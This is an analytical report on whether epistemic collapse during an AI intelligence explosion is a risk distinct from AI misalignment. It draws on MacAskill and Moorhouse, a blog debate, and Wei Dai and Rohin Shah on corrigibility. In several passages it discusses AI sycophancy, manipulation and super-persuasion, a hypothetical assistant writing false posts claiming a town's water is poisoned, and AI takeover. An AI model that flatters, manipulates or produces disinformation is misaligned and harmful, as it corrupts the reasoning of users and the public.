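# Is Epistemic Collapse in an Intelligence Explosion a Separate Catastrophic Risk from Misaligned AI?

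## What an intelligence explosion, alignment and epistemic collapse mean

Epistemic collapse is a breakdown of the shared methods and trusted sources a society uses to decide what is true. Some writers on risks from artificial intelligence (AI) fear that AI could cause one by speeding up discovery until scientists, courts, newspapers and voters can no longer check what they hear. They think this could happen even if AI systems do what their developers want. If they are right, this danger differs from the one at the centre of most AI safety research, a powerful system pursuing aims nobody intended.

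In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject an all-or-nothing view common among people who expect AI far smarter than humans. On that view, either developers fail to align the AI and humanity loses power for good, or they succeed and the AI then solves every other problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse think alignment leaves several problems open, including whether AI will improve or distort a society's collective reasoning. They call AI's large effects on individual and collective reasoning, good and bad, "epistemic disruption", of which collapse would be the worst form.

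### The feedback loop

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI doing AI research, that compresses years of progress into months or less. Researchers at an AI company think of a change to a model or its training, write the code, run an experiment on a large bank of chips, and keep the change if it helps. Current models already do part of this work. A better model does more of it, so its successor arrives sooner and does even more.

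MacAskill and Moorhouse quantified the idea in early 2025. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers needed to do the same work, grows about 25-fold a year. This estimate combines two trends. Running a model of a given ability gets roughly ten times cheaper each year, and the stock of chips available for running models grows about two and a half times. This growth has little effect on total research effort while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But if the trends last until AI contributes as much as all human researchers combined, and we count each contribution as one unit, then a year later humans will contribute 1.04 units and AI 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26. On this basis, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years.

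More effort does not buy progress in proportion, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labour a mere doubling would take. A model's ability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as people, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a very simple economic model (Cobb-Douglas, with labour and chips weighted equally):

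rate of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the chips held fixed, a two- to threefold speed-up therefore takes four to nine times the labour. The labour must then keep rising to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. The loop sustains itself only if gains in AI labour stay ahead of this rising difficulty. Hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could all prevent that, as Geoffrey Hinton and others acknowledged in a paper that Infocom summarised.

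### Where things stood in late 2026

By autumn 2026 there was evidence of a real speed-up in AI progress at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The philosopher Toby Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 times from the published test scores. He allows for the fact that one of the models came from a much bigger training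 run, which usually brings a one-off jump. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. But according to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based that judgement on its rate of progress and the models it expects, not on what it has observed from current models.

A doubling with people still in charge falls short of a loop that runs by itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and describes humans as still central to the work. Inventing new methods looks harder for the systems than carrying out set tasks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether recent models could devise a training technique as good as one from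 a human-written paper they had never seen, and the best attempts reached 15% of the paper's gains. In an essay quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote at the end of November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. These limits offer little reassurance about 2027, because METR looked for bottlenecks and, as Rodriguez reports, found none likely to get in the way within a year. Still, METR measured AI progress at a single company, on tasks that are easy to grade, and it remains a supposition that AI could bring a century of discovery across medicine, physics and political thought in a few years.

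### Two senses of alignment

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the narrow sense of "alignment", in which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he called this "intent alignment" and gave the standard example of misalignment, a system that wants a future with a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

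In this report, technical alignment means only that an AI system tries to do what its developers or users intend. An assistant that buys apples because it believes its user likes them is aligned, even if the user prefers oranges. An aligned system can also be wrong about morality or its user's psychology, and making it smarter would make it more useful without making it more aligned. Technical misalignment means that a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The outcome researchers fear most from it is AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control of the future from humans.

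Broad alignment is a much stronger condition. It requires that the effects of AI serve people's real interests, including their ability to reason well. Suppose a user asks an assistant for two hundred posts, each in a different voice, claiming that the water in a neighbouring town is poisoned. The claim is false and the user knows it. The assistant writes the posts, and writes them well, with no purpose of its own. It has tried to do what its user wanted, so it is technically aligned. It is not broadly aligned, because the people of the town now have a worse grip on a matter that concerns them closely. (The example assumes a developer who left such requests to the user's discretion. If the developer had meant the assistant to refuse, writing the posts would go against the developer's intentions as well.)

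Some researchers disliked the narrow definition of alignment from the start because it excludes the problem of protecting people's values and judgement from manipulation and from arguments that are persuasive but wrong, which they thought urgent. A well-meaning AI might supply such arguments at the user's own request. Their complaint about priorities is fair, but only the narrow definition works for asking whether epistemic collapse is a separate risk. If "aligned" already meant "good for people's reasoning", then by definition aligned AI could not wreck a society's reasoning.

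Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can count as evidence about either misaligned or aligned AI, depending on what the developer intended. A system that flatters users is technically misaligned if its developer wanted frank answers, but not if the developer set out to please customers, who may also be content with the result.

### Collapse, misinformation and disagreement

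With ordinary misinformation, the means of correction work. If a newspaper prints a false unemployment figure, the statistics office publishes the right one, rival papers report the mistake, and most readers accept the correction. The false figure can still do a great deal of harm before the correction arrives, and some readers will never see it corrected.

Disagreement is also different from epistemic collapse, and is often healthy. Two economists may argue for thirty years about whether a minimum wage reduces the number of jobs, but they consult the same employment records, and each could name a result that would count against their own view.

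In an epistemic collapse, most people no longer accept the findings of any statistics office, court or laboratory, and they have no agreed way of choosing a replacement. Both of the previous cases assume that this has not happened. Lies can cause such a collapse, but so could true discoveries, if they came so fast that nobody could test them and people gave up trying to tell them from false ones.

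In an intelligence explosion, technology may accelerate while human learning and institutions do not. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that the past century brought all the technical change it did, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They also imagine history running ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped to negotiate its end, thought that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and far riskier. A government can decide badly in a hurry while its citizens still agree on the facts. But replicating an experiment or hearing a court case also takes time, and a society that stopped doing such things for lack of time would lose much of what settles its disputes.

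Collapse also comes in degrees. A country might lose any common way of judging medical claims but still agree about football results, and there is no accepted measure of how much must be lost before it counts as collapse. Under the definition, a society in which everyone puts every question to the same AI system and believes the answer has not collapsed, because it has a trusted, shared source. But if the system began to go wrong, people might have no other way to notice.

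### Catastrophe, existential catastrophe and risk factors

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, such as millions of deaths. Researchers define the threshold differently, so comparing probabilities from different studies is unsafe without checking what each one counted as catastrophic.

"Existential catastrophe" is a narrower term. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This includes extinction, but also the permanent loss of most of that potential, as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Some researchers worry that existential catastrophe could also come through gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture, without any seizure of power. On Ord's definition, an epistemic collapse that killed no one could still be existential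 if humanity never recovered from it, but one that ended after fifty years would not be, however much misery it caused.

Ord also uses the idea of a risk factor, a condition that makes other catastrophes more likely without being one itself. His standard example is war between great powers, which might leave humanity's prospects intact but would make the use of terrible weapons more likely and cooperation against other dangers harder. The size of a risk factor is the chance of catastrophe with the condition present minus the chance with it absent. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an engineered pandemic killing hundreds of millions of people is 2% in a world where the public believes its health authorities and 5% in a world where nobody believes anyone. Epistemic collapse then adds three percentage points to the risk, even though the virus would be listed as the cause of the deaths.

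### Four questions

People who ask whether epistemic collapse is "separate" from misaligned AI can mean several things, and the answer may differ for each. The four questions below distinguish these meanings. This report uses them to sort the evidence, but no author in the debate proposed them as a test.

1. **Could it happen with technically aligned AI?** If only systems with unintended aims could bring it about, epistemic collapse would be one more consequence of misalignment, and solving alignment would remove it.
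2. **Does it have its own mechanism?** Aligned AI is not enough to establish this. A general could use perfectly obedient systems to seize power and then shut down the press and the universities. The country's shared knowledge would be in ruins, but the cause would be a coup.
3. **Could it reach catastrophe without another disaster?** Here the alternative is that it works only as a risk factor, by making wars, pandemics or an AI takeover more likely or harder to stop.
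4. **Does it need remedies that alignment research does not supply?** Training AI systems to be honest might turn out to protect public reasoning as well. If it did, the two dangers could be distinct in theory and still call for much the same work.

Epistemic collapse might happen with aligned AI, have its own mechanism and need its own remedies, but still kill people only through some other disaster. It would then be a separate risk factor, which is a weaker claim than calling it a separate catastrophe, though it would possibly be just as important to act on.

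## The argument that alignment would leave people unable to tell what is true

The case that aligned AI could still cause epistemic collapse comes mainly from two 2025 texts. In one section of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list four ways AI could damage a society's reasoning and three ways it could improve it, and they expect more good than harm. A blog post written in response, *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* (originally *Beware Epistemic Collapse*), accepts both lists but argues that the improvements would fail just when people needed them. Its author appears to be Ben Norman, a London undergraduate whose profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, links to the newsletter that carries the post.

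### A century of new beliefs in ten years

Both texts start from the idea of a century's progress in a decade. If the century after 1925 had taken ten years, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. MacAskill and Moorhouse also count ideas among the century's products, including quantum theory, secular human rights, decolonisation, fascism and Maoism. Someone who turned thirty in 1925 would have had to make sense of all of them by the age of forty.

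Even a century may be too short a comparison. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the last thousand years instead, which brought Protestantism, atheism, the theory of evolution and the scientific method. The scientific method changed how people settle questions. A society going through that kind of change can't simply check new claims by its old methods, because those methods are changing too.

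Meanwhile, institutions would keep their existing timetables. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be partly because the agency must give at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. If discovery ran ten times faster, those fifteen days would cover five months' worth of new results at today's pace.

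Norman quotes MacAskill's comparison with a medieval king who must suddenly replace his bows and arrows with nuclear weapons to fight an enemy he has never heard of, while learning that he is descended from monkeys and that his god doesn't exist. Everything the king hears is true, but he has no time to test any of it and little reason to believe the people who tell him.

### Four harms and three benefits

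Governments and others already spend perhaps ten billion dollars a year on propaganda, and companies spend hundreds of billions on digital advertising, where they quickly learn what works. Anyone who can build a more persuasive machine could therefore make a lot of money. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect "super-persuasion," where anyone could eventually have the equivalent of an army of the best lawyers, lobbyists and marketers arguing for any falsehood they liked.

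People may also stop listening to arguments. If an AI can make an equally good case for either side of a question, people can no longer judge which side is right by how good its case is, and a sensible person will give arguments less weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this stubbornness against persuasion. It could do damage even if propaganda convinced nobody, because people who have learned to distrust clever arguments will also distrust sound ones, including those from AI systems that could have helped them.

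Harmful ideas have often spread without AI. The belief that Jews murdered Christians to use their blood in rituals lasted for centuries, and the belief in witches led to tens of thousands of executions in early modern Europe. Followers of some ideologies have to explain away contrary evidence, which protects those ideologies. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the worst falsehoods have been held back partly because people who believe them tend to do badly in practical life. They think this check could weaken as people's survival and success come to depend less on what they believe, while AI makes it easier to search for the ideas that spread best.

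The last harm MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is that AI might discover something true and very important, and society might ignore it. They accept that new truths could disrupt the social order, as heliocentrism and the theory of evolution did, but they think the bigger danger may be that institutions continue with their old plans out of inertia or vested interest.

None of these harms requires an AI with aims of its own. An AI that spreads falsehoods may be doing just what its user wants, as with the posts about poisoned water, and an AI that makes a great discovery is not to blame if nobody acts on it.

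The first benefit MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is fact and argument checking. They think Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, has worked better than earlier fact-checking on social media, largely because it quickly adds a written explanation to a misleading post instead of just a warning. AI could write such notes faster, point out manipulative arguments as well as false claims, and keep discussing a hard question long after a person would have lost patience. Second, AI forecasters could earn trust by making predictions that came true, and people might extend that trust to questions that are harder to check. When the paper came out, human experts were still better forecasters than the best models. The third benefit, augmented and automated wisdom, is good AI advice on matters such as the effects of a policy or a difficult ethical choice.

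They also expect competition to help, because they assume users prefer honest and reliable models. They conclude that AI's effect on reasoning will "likely be positive overall", but they don't explain how they weighed the benefits against the harms.

### Why the remedies might fail

Norman agrees that the benefits would help, but objects that each relies on something an intelligence explosion might take away. He thinks Community Notes works because users who disagree about the facts still mostly agree about what counts as evidence. For instance, a note that links to hospital records will persuade only readers who accept such records as evidence.

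Norman finds the case for automated forecasting stronger, but a forecaster needs time to build a track record, and some people may reject even an excellent one, as some reject the evidence on climate change. Wise advice doesn't help people who can't tell it from manipulation, or who don't want to hear it because they feel their most basic beliefs are under attack. Norman expects some people to accept everything AI tells them, others to reject it all, and most to swing between the two. He sees milder versions of this in the slow acceptance of evolution and in conspiracy theories about Covid.

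He also doubts that the market would reward honesty, because customers can't choose the more truthful AI if they can't tell which one it is, and many might prefer one that comforts them. As evidence, he cites social media, where he says people consistently choose content that confirms their biases, and the sycophancy of current AI systems.

Norman also considers the possibility that AI might become good enough at changing minds to persuade everyone of the truth. He worries that people would then depend on the AI and on whatever values its developers, or a small group in control of it, had given it.

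He adds new sources of confusion to MacAskill and Moorhouse's list. One is digital resurrection, in which an AI uses a dead person's writings and recordings to imitate them convincingly. An AI imitating someone's dead grandmother might phone them with advice and share memories that only she should have, some of which it guessed from the data. Another is preference extrapolation. If an AI predicted a person's choices with 99.9% accuracy and explained them by unconscious drives the person never knew about, it would be unclear whether the person or the AI was the better authority on what that person wants.

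Norman's most radical worry concerns human enhancement, by which he means brain implants and other ways of improving the mind, including having an AI process and simplify nearly everything a person reads. He expects many people to refuse it out of fear or strong aversion. He thinks they would then be like children in a world run by adults they couldn't understand, and that democracy would become impossible between groups so far apart.

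The post includes a short story, written with Claude's help and set in 2034, two years into an intelligence explosion. It follows Sarah, a teacher who has refused all enhancement. Her enhanced sister sends her news that an AI has checked, but Sarah can't check the AI. Her dead mother phones with advice about her divorce. Her brother believes every AI announcement and her best friend believes none. Anyone in the story can have enhancement, so Sarah has fallen behind by choice, though Norman asks how free that choice was. The story illustrates his fear without giving evidence that it will come true.

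### The argument in steps

Neither text sets the argument out formally. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. An intelligence explosion would produce a century's worth of discoveries in a decade or less, and some would overturn beliefs that people regard as fundamental.
2. People and institutions could not learn, test and debate fast enough to keep up.
3. AI would also make it harder to judge ordinary claims, by supplying persuasive arguments for anything, imitating the dead, and telling people what they really want.
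4. AI fact-checkers, forecasters and advisers would help only if people could agree on which of them to trust, and under these conditions they could not.
5. People who refused enhancement would be unable to follow the reasoning of those who accepted it, and so would lose their part in deciding what is true.
6. All of this could happen even if AI systems did what their developers and users intended.

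Therefore, an intelligence explosion would probably cause epistemic collapse even if researchers had solved technical alignment.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise. Without it, the first three describe a confusing decade in which people have excellent help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the first two premises and much of the third, but they are hopeful because they expect the help to work.

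### How the premises stand up

A comment below *Thoughts on Epistemic Collapse* challenges several of these premises. Norman asked what would happen if superintelligence showed that our assumptions about causality, consciousness or even logic were wrong. The commenter doubts that it would matter much, because scholars already argue about causality and consciousness, and nobody needs the answer to understand American politics. The commenter adds that some philosophers even reject seemingly obvious axioms of logic and still live much like everyone else.

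This is a good objection to the most dramatic version of the first premise, but some abstract questions have practical consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse think societies may soon have to decide whether AI systems should have legal rights, perhaps including wages and political representation, and the right decision could depend on which theory of consciousness is true. The post's author replied to the commenter that the trouble would come less from a discovery itself than from the factions that formed around it. The premise therefore holds for discoveries that affect law, money or status, which are probably a small share of the discoveries that would astonish a philosopher.

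The commenter also pointed out that everyone already takes most of their knowledge on trust. Few people have checked for themselves that the Earth goes round the Sun. Norman similarly notes near the end of his post that most people trust aeroplanes without understanding how they fly. People can therefore benefit from a discovery they don't understand, as long as they rely on the right experts. The commenter thought scrutiny would lead people to the right experts, since anyone willing to make the effort can examine a source's reasoning and warn others if it is nonsense.

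Scrutiny of this kind needs only a few diligent people, if the rest listen to them. But the commenter admitted that it can be painstaking, and in an intelligence explosion there would be far more to check. AI could do much of the work, though people would then have to decide whether to trust the AI. Most people would surely go on trusting something, so Norman's question of why they would trust "anything" overstates the problem. The fourth premise still holds in the weaker form that large groups might trust different sources and have no agreed way of choosing between them.

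The commenter's best argument is that people tend to be right when a mistake would harm them. Some people believe the Earth is only a few thousand years old, and this does them little harm because hardly anything in their lives depends on its age. But nearly everyone knows which side of the road to drive on, and the few who can't learn it usually don't drive much. If people are mostly wrong about things that don't affect them, an intelligence explosion could spread many strange beliefs and daily life could still function.

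But some mistakes barely hurt the person who makes them, yet greatly harm everyone when millions of people make them. For example, one voter with a false belief about a vaccine or a foreign enemy almost never changes the result of an election, and so has little personal reason to correct the belief, but ten million such voters may change what the government does. MacAskill and Moorhouse's point about viral ideologies suggests AI could make this problem worse. If AI took over more of the practical work of living, a person could be wrong about nutrition, farming or money and still live well. The better the AI worked, the less people would suffer from their own errors, and the less they would learn from them.

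The commenter agreed that Norman had raised a worrying point about the exclusion of unenhanced people, but observed that some people are already far better placed than others to judge what is true, and this has not led to disaster. Norman replied that present inequalities concern what people believe, whereas enhancement would change how they think and might lead to systems that unenhanced people could not use. That could happen, but perhaps not early in an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, and brain implants are presumably another. Reliance on an AI to filter everything one reads could come much sooner.

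Even then, if enhanced people shared sound methods that others couldn't follow, the society would still have a way of deciding what was true. It would have unjustly shut many of its members out of the process, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to epistemic collapse.

Digital resurrection also does little to support the conclusion. Sarah knows that her mother is dead, and she has heard of the technology. The call may lead her to a bad decision about her divorce, but it doesn't affect how a court or a laboratory establishes facts. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect people to want imitations of politicians, which could do more public damage.

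Preference extrapolation is more troubling because people can check an AI's predictions about their behavior but not what it tells them about their unconscious drives. An AI might predict perfectly that a smoker will light another cigarette without settling whether he wants to quit. If it then explains his unconscious drives to him, he may believe the explanation only because the predictions came true. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for a similar effect when they suggest that trust in AI forecasts could carry over to more controversial questions. Whether this is a benefit or a harm depends on whether the AI is as reliable on those questions as it is on forecasts.

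Their assumption about the market is only partly right. Competition should reward accuracy where users discover mistakes, since a traveller who misses a train because of a wrong answer has a reason to switch to another AI. But someone whose AI agrees with a false political opinion may never find out that it is false, and may like the AI better for agreeing, so competition may reward flattery in such cases.

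A narrower argument survives these objections. On public questions where few people can check the answer and individuals suffer little from their own mistakes, rapid discovery and easy persuasion could split a society into groups that trust different sources. This could happen even with technically aligned AI, at least if developers built it to do whatever users wanted. The split could affect decisions about war, public health and the rights of AI systems, even if people still agreed on everyday facts such as train times. The argument explains how a split could happen, but doesn't provide a way to estimate how likely it is.

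### The author's second thoughts

In a note he later added at the top of the post, Norman says he is 70% confident that epistemic collapse would occur during an intelligence explosion, but only 30% confident in the specific claims he made about it. He also now finds much of his original language overly dramatic. The two numbers are compatible, since he can be fairly sure that collapse would happen but unsure how. But his own argument can't be the main support for the 70%, and he doesn't say what is. The note also describes collapse loosely, as a far more severe version of epistemic disruption, while the post defines it as a systemic breakdown. The 70% may therefore include outcomes that fall well short of a breakdown.

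In March 2026 he added that a set of AI tools for collective reasoning, proposed by Forethought, the research group that published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, would probably prevent collapse if society managed to adopt them. He called that "a big if", and his figures suggest how big. Let *p* be the chance that society adopts the tools. If they would "probably" work, the chance of collapse with them is below 0.5, and without them it can't be more than 1. An overall chance of 0.7 then requires

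0.7 < 0.5*p* + (1 − *p*)

so *p* must be below 0.6. With less extreme numbers it falls much further. If the chance of collapse were 20% with the tools and 90% without them, *p* would be about 29%. Norman did not do this calculation himself, and he may have settled on 70% before he read about the tools. But if he still holds both views, his pessimism depends heavily on his doubt that people would adopt tools he thinks would probably work.

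## Whether aligned AI would solve the problem itself

Norman doubts that people would adopt good tools for reasoning in time. An optimist can reply that they wouldn't have to, because an intelligence explosion would soon produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An aligned superintelligence could presumably work out how to restore public trust, just as it could work out how to cure a disease.

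### The dilemma

This is the all-or-nothing view again, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* states as a dilemma in order to answer it. Applied to public reasoning, it goes like this:

1. Superintelligence will be either catastrophically misaligned or aligned.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and it will hardly matter whether people can tell what is true.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to repair whatever has gone wrong with their reasoning.

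Therefore, everything except alignment can wait.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, a chemist who searches for drugs by hand this year makes a difference only until the AI arrives. Epistemic collapse would be similar if repairing the damage could wait until superintelligence arrived and the people in charge of it then wanted to repair the damage.

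The second premise covers only what happens after a takeover. Before that, people have to decide whether to believe researchers who warn that a system is unsafe, and a public that can't tell a sound warning from a false one is more likely to allow a dangerous system to be deployed. So public reasoning could affect whether AI turns out aligned or misaligned. Most of the dispute, though, is about the third premise, which assumes that what people could do with an aligned superintelligence is what they would do.

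### Whether the help would come in time

The reply most relevant to epistemic collapse comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who think AI might well become able to disrupt a society's reasoning before it becomes able to govern disruptive AI competently. They don't estimate how long the gap would last.

In an intelligence explosion, the gap might be short. If it would take five years to close at today's pace, and everything ran ten times faster, it would close in six months. A society can survive six months of confusion. The reply therefore works only if the damage outlasts the gap, and damage to trust might. Someone who decides in March that every clever argument from an AI is a trick has no obvious reason to make an exception in September for an AI that argues even better, and its skill would be grounds for more suspicion. But a superintelligence could also earn trust without argument, by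 curing people. That would probably restore its reputation in medicine quite fast, but do much less for it on questions such as immigration or the rights of AI systems, where it couldn't point to such visible results.

Institutions would also adapt slowly. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) compares AI safety to commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per kilometre travelled took fifty years to fall about a hundredfold, even though everyone in the industry badly wanted them to fall. An intelligence explosion would allow far less time. The post is about AI safety in general, but the comparison also holds for public reasoning, where people have less incentive than airlines to learn from mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate even with superintelligent help, and that officials will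 base their decisions partly on what they learned before the explosion began.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that some opportunities close early. Most of its examples concern weapons, outer space and the distribution of power. Its final sorting of challenges puts epistemic disruption among those that arise early, but not among those with closing windows. It may belong in both groups. One of the paper's examples is a deal in which the United States and China agree to share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but only while neither knows who will win. The same reasoning applies to AI fact-checkers. Two political parties could agree today on how to test one, because neither knows whose claims it will correct more often. Once it has published a thousand corrections,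 seven hundred of them against one party, that party is unlikely to agree to the test.

Habits could also limit how long there is to change the way AI systems behave. In a paper whose abstract appears in Forethought's *Our research*, James Tillman identifies four sources of inertia in that behavior: training data, company processes, users' habits and public expectations. If people spend ten years with assistants that flatter them, few may want a frank one when a developer later offers it.

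### Whether anyone would ask for it

Even if good advice were available in time, leaders might not get it. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, procurement and confidentiality rules in early 2025 made it hard for British and American civil servants in sensitive posts to use the most powerful publicly available models. Governments can change those rules, but a leader who doesn't want to hear the advice is a harder problem. Officials can already consult impartial experts, yet they often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology instead. They could choose AI advisers the same way.

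A developer could give leaders an AI adviser that confirms whatever they already believe, or one that argues back. The first kind can be technically aligned, and superintelligence would only make it better at telling leaders what they want to hear. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want developers to decide early what character their models should have and to write it into model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

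Competition might push leaders somewhat toward taking good advice, since a general who ignores it may lose to one who follows it. But a politician who benefits from public confusion loses nothing by letting it continue. He can ask his superintelligent adviser for accurate information about his rivals without ever asking it to help voters understand the budget.

### An obedient AI and the people it obeys

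Even if a user sincerely wants good advice and an AI sincerely tries to give it, Wei Dai doubts that the arrangement is safe (*The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, 2019). Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, had earlier described two ways obedient AI could corrupt the values and judgement of the people it serves.

One is accidental. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they were trained on, and someone who searches for inputs that fool them can usually find some. Dai thinks human judgement probably has the same weakness and works sensibly only in a fairly small range of situations. Suppose a woman asks her AI assistant to help her work out what she owes to future generations. It drafts forty arguments, notices which ones move her, and develops those. The assistant is trying to help, but it is also searching for whatever she finds most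 convincing, and it may find an argument that convinces her because of a blind spot in her judgement.

Unlike image classifiers, people can notice when a problem is beyond them and stop to think, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. People have used explicit reasoning to cope with a world very unlike the one in which they evolved. Dai grants that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but the check fails when both err in the same direction, as they do when someone wants a conclusion to be true.

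The other way is for people to deliberately use their own obedient AIs to manipulate one another. Dai thinks the attacker has an advantage here because success is easy to measure. The attacker's AI can check whether the target now believes what the attacker intended. A defender's AI has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify that distinction as a training target. This gives some support to the claim that disruptive AI would arrive before the AI that could manage it, but the argument is based on incentives and difficulty, and no measurements support it.

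The 2019 post sets these worries in a larger argument. A good long-term future, Dai says, depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he knows of five ways AI could allow that:

- People solve the important problems first and program in the answers.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, which Dai calls solving metaphilosophy, and program that in.
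- The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or from simulations of them.
- Humanity halts technological progress after AI arrives and spends thousands or millions of years thinking.
- AIs stay corrigible, meaning open to correction by their users, and protect the users who care about philosophy until those users have solved the problems.

Dai thinks each would be hard to carry out without something going wrong. One commenter called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that when people look for an easy solution for years and find only hard ones, that is evidence the problem is hard. This seems fair, though such evidence is not proof.

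The last item is close to the optimistic half of the dilemma, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defended it in an exchange below the post. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy will also worry about having their values corrupted, and that a corrigible AI that knows this will be careful. If some questions are dangerous even to ask the overseer, the AI can postpone them until it and the overseer have a theory of how values get corrupted. Shah regarded deliberate manipulation as mainly an incentive problem for policy to address.

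Dai replied that competing companies will sell AI that obeys its customers, so customers would need to be as careful as Shah's overseers. If the AI obeyed the companies instead, they would hold enormous power, which also corrupts people. Shah hoped that most of the power would lie with overseers, and that governance would stop ordinary users from doing serious harm to others. This arrangement might well prevent a collapse of public reasoning from causing disaster, but partly because the public's views would matter less.

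Shah's answer is convincing for one cautious overseer with plenty of time. It is weaker for a hundred million customers, because everyone would be in a hurry if a century of discoveries arrived in a decade. An AI that puts off dangerous questions for a year will lose customers to one that answers them now.

### Whether philosophy would keep up

Shah's strongest suggestion was that the AI could help solve metaphilosophy itself. Dai thinks it probably couldn't help much, because metaphilosophy is a philosophical problem too, and AI is likely to be better at technical work. He expects companies to spend more on technical ability because customers will pay more for it. He also sees risk in the obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning, which is to train a model to imitate human philosophers. Shah pointed out that philosophy already lags behind technology, so the question is whether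 AI would widen the gap faster than it would have grown anyway. He suggested that AI might even narrow the gap, because humans are only just capable of philosophy and there could be more room for improvement there than in engineering. He described these intuitions as extremely fragile and probably wrong.

The matter was still open seven years later. One topic of *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Forethought's 2026 interview with Dai, is whether the wisdom of the best AI systems must lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, maths and science. Even if it didn't lag, people might not be able to tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, a problem covered in another Forethought episode. A programmer can run code, and a mathematician can check a proof line by line. But when a philosophical argument is beyond people's competence, they have little to go on except whether it convinces them,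 and a manipulative argument would convince them too.

In an epistemic collapse, the lag would do most harm where the facts don't settle a dispute, as with the moral status of AI, or where people disagree about what should count as evidence. It matters less for ordinary factual disputes, since a court can decide who signed a contract without a theory of knowledge. Much of Dai's concern is with the far future, and when another commenter asked whether a pretty good future needs so much philosophy, he accepted that there was a significant chance of getting lucky.

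### What counts as aligned

The discussion above uses "aligned" in the narrow sense. In the broad sense, an AI that leaves its users deluded is not aligned, even if it faithfully follows their instructions, so epistemic collapse is a kind of misalignment.

Some researchers do talk this way. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss AI systems that pursue knowledge without sustained human input and change what other people know, for example as scientists, journalists or archivists. They fear that human review of these systems' work could become obsolete, that the systems could manipulate people, and that innovation could become so fast that society would struggle to adapt. This is close to Norman's picture, but they attribute the resulting loss of skills and "epistemic drift" to "poorly aligned" agents. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026)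 go further in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*. They think the main danger of very capable AI is that it amplifies human power and contradictions, and speeds up events until societies lose the margin of error that let them live with bad institutions. They call this alignment failure even though it doesn't require any AI to have hostile intentions.

The broad usage has a practical basis, because developers decide how their models behave. If all of them trained their models to be candid and to refuse requests for propaganda, much of the danger would disappear. But a case with two advisers suggests that the fault can't always be found in a particular AI system.

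Say a government wants to release an AI-designed mosquito that would wipe out malaria. The governing party and the opposition each give their supporters an AI adviser, and the developers let each party decide how its adviser behaves. One party asks for the best case for release and the other for the best case against. Neither adviser lies, but each picks out true findings that favour its side, answers every question patiently, and explains what is wrong with the other side's experts. After a year, the two parties' supporters accept different field trials, laboratories and ecologists, and there is no body whose verdict both would respect.

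Under the narrow definition, both AIs are aligned. An auditor who looked for hidden aims would find none, and both customers are satisfied. Under the broad definition, both AIs are misaligned, because voters are now worse at judging whether the mosquito is safe.

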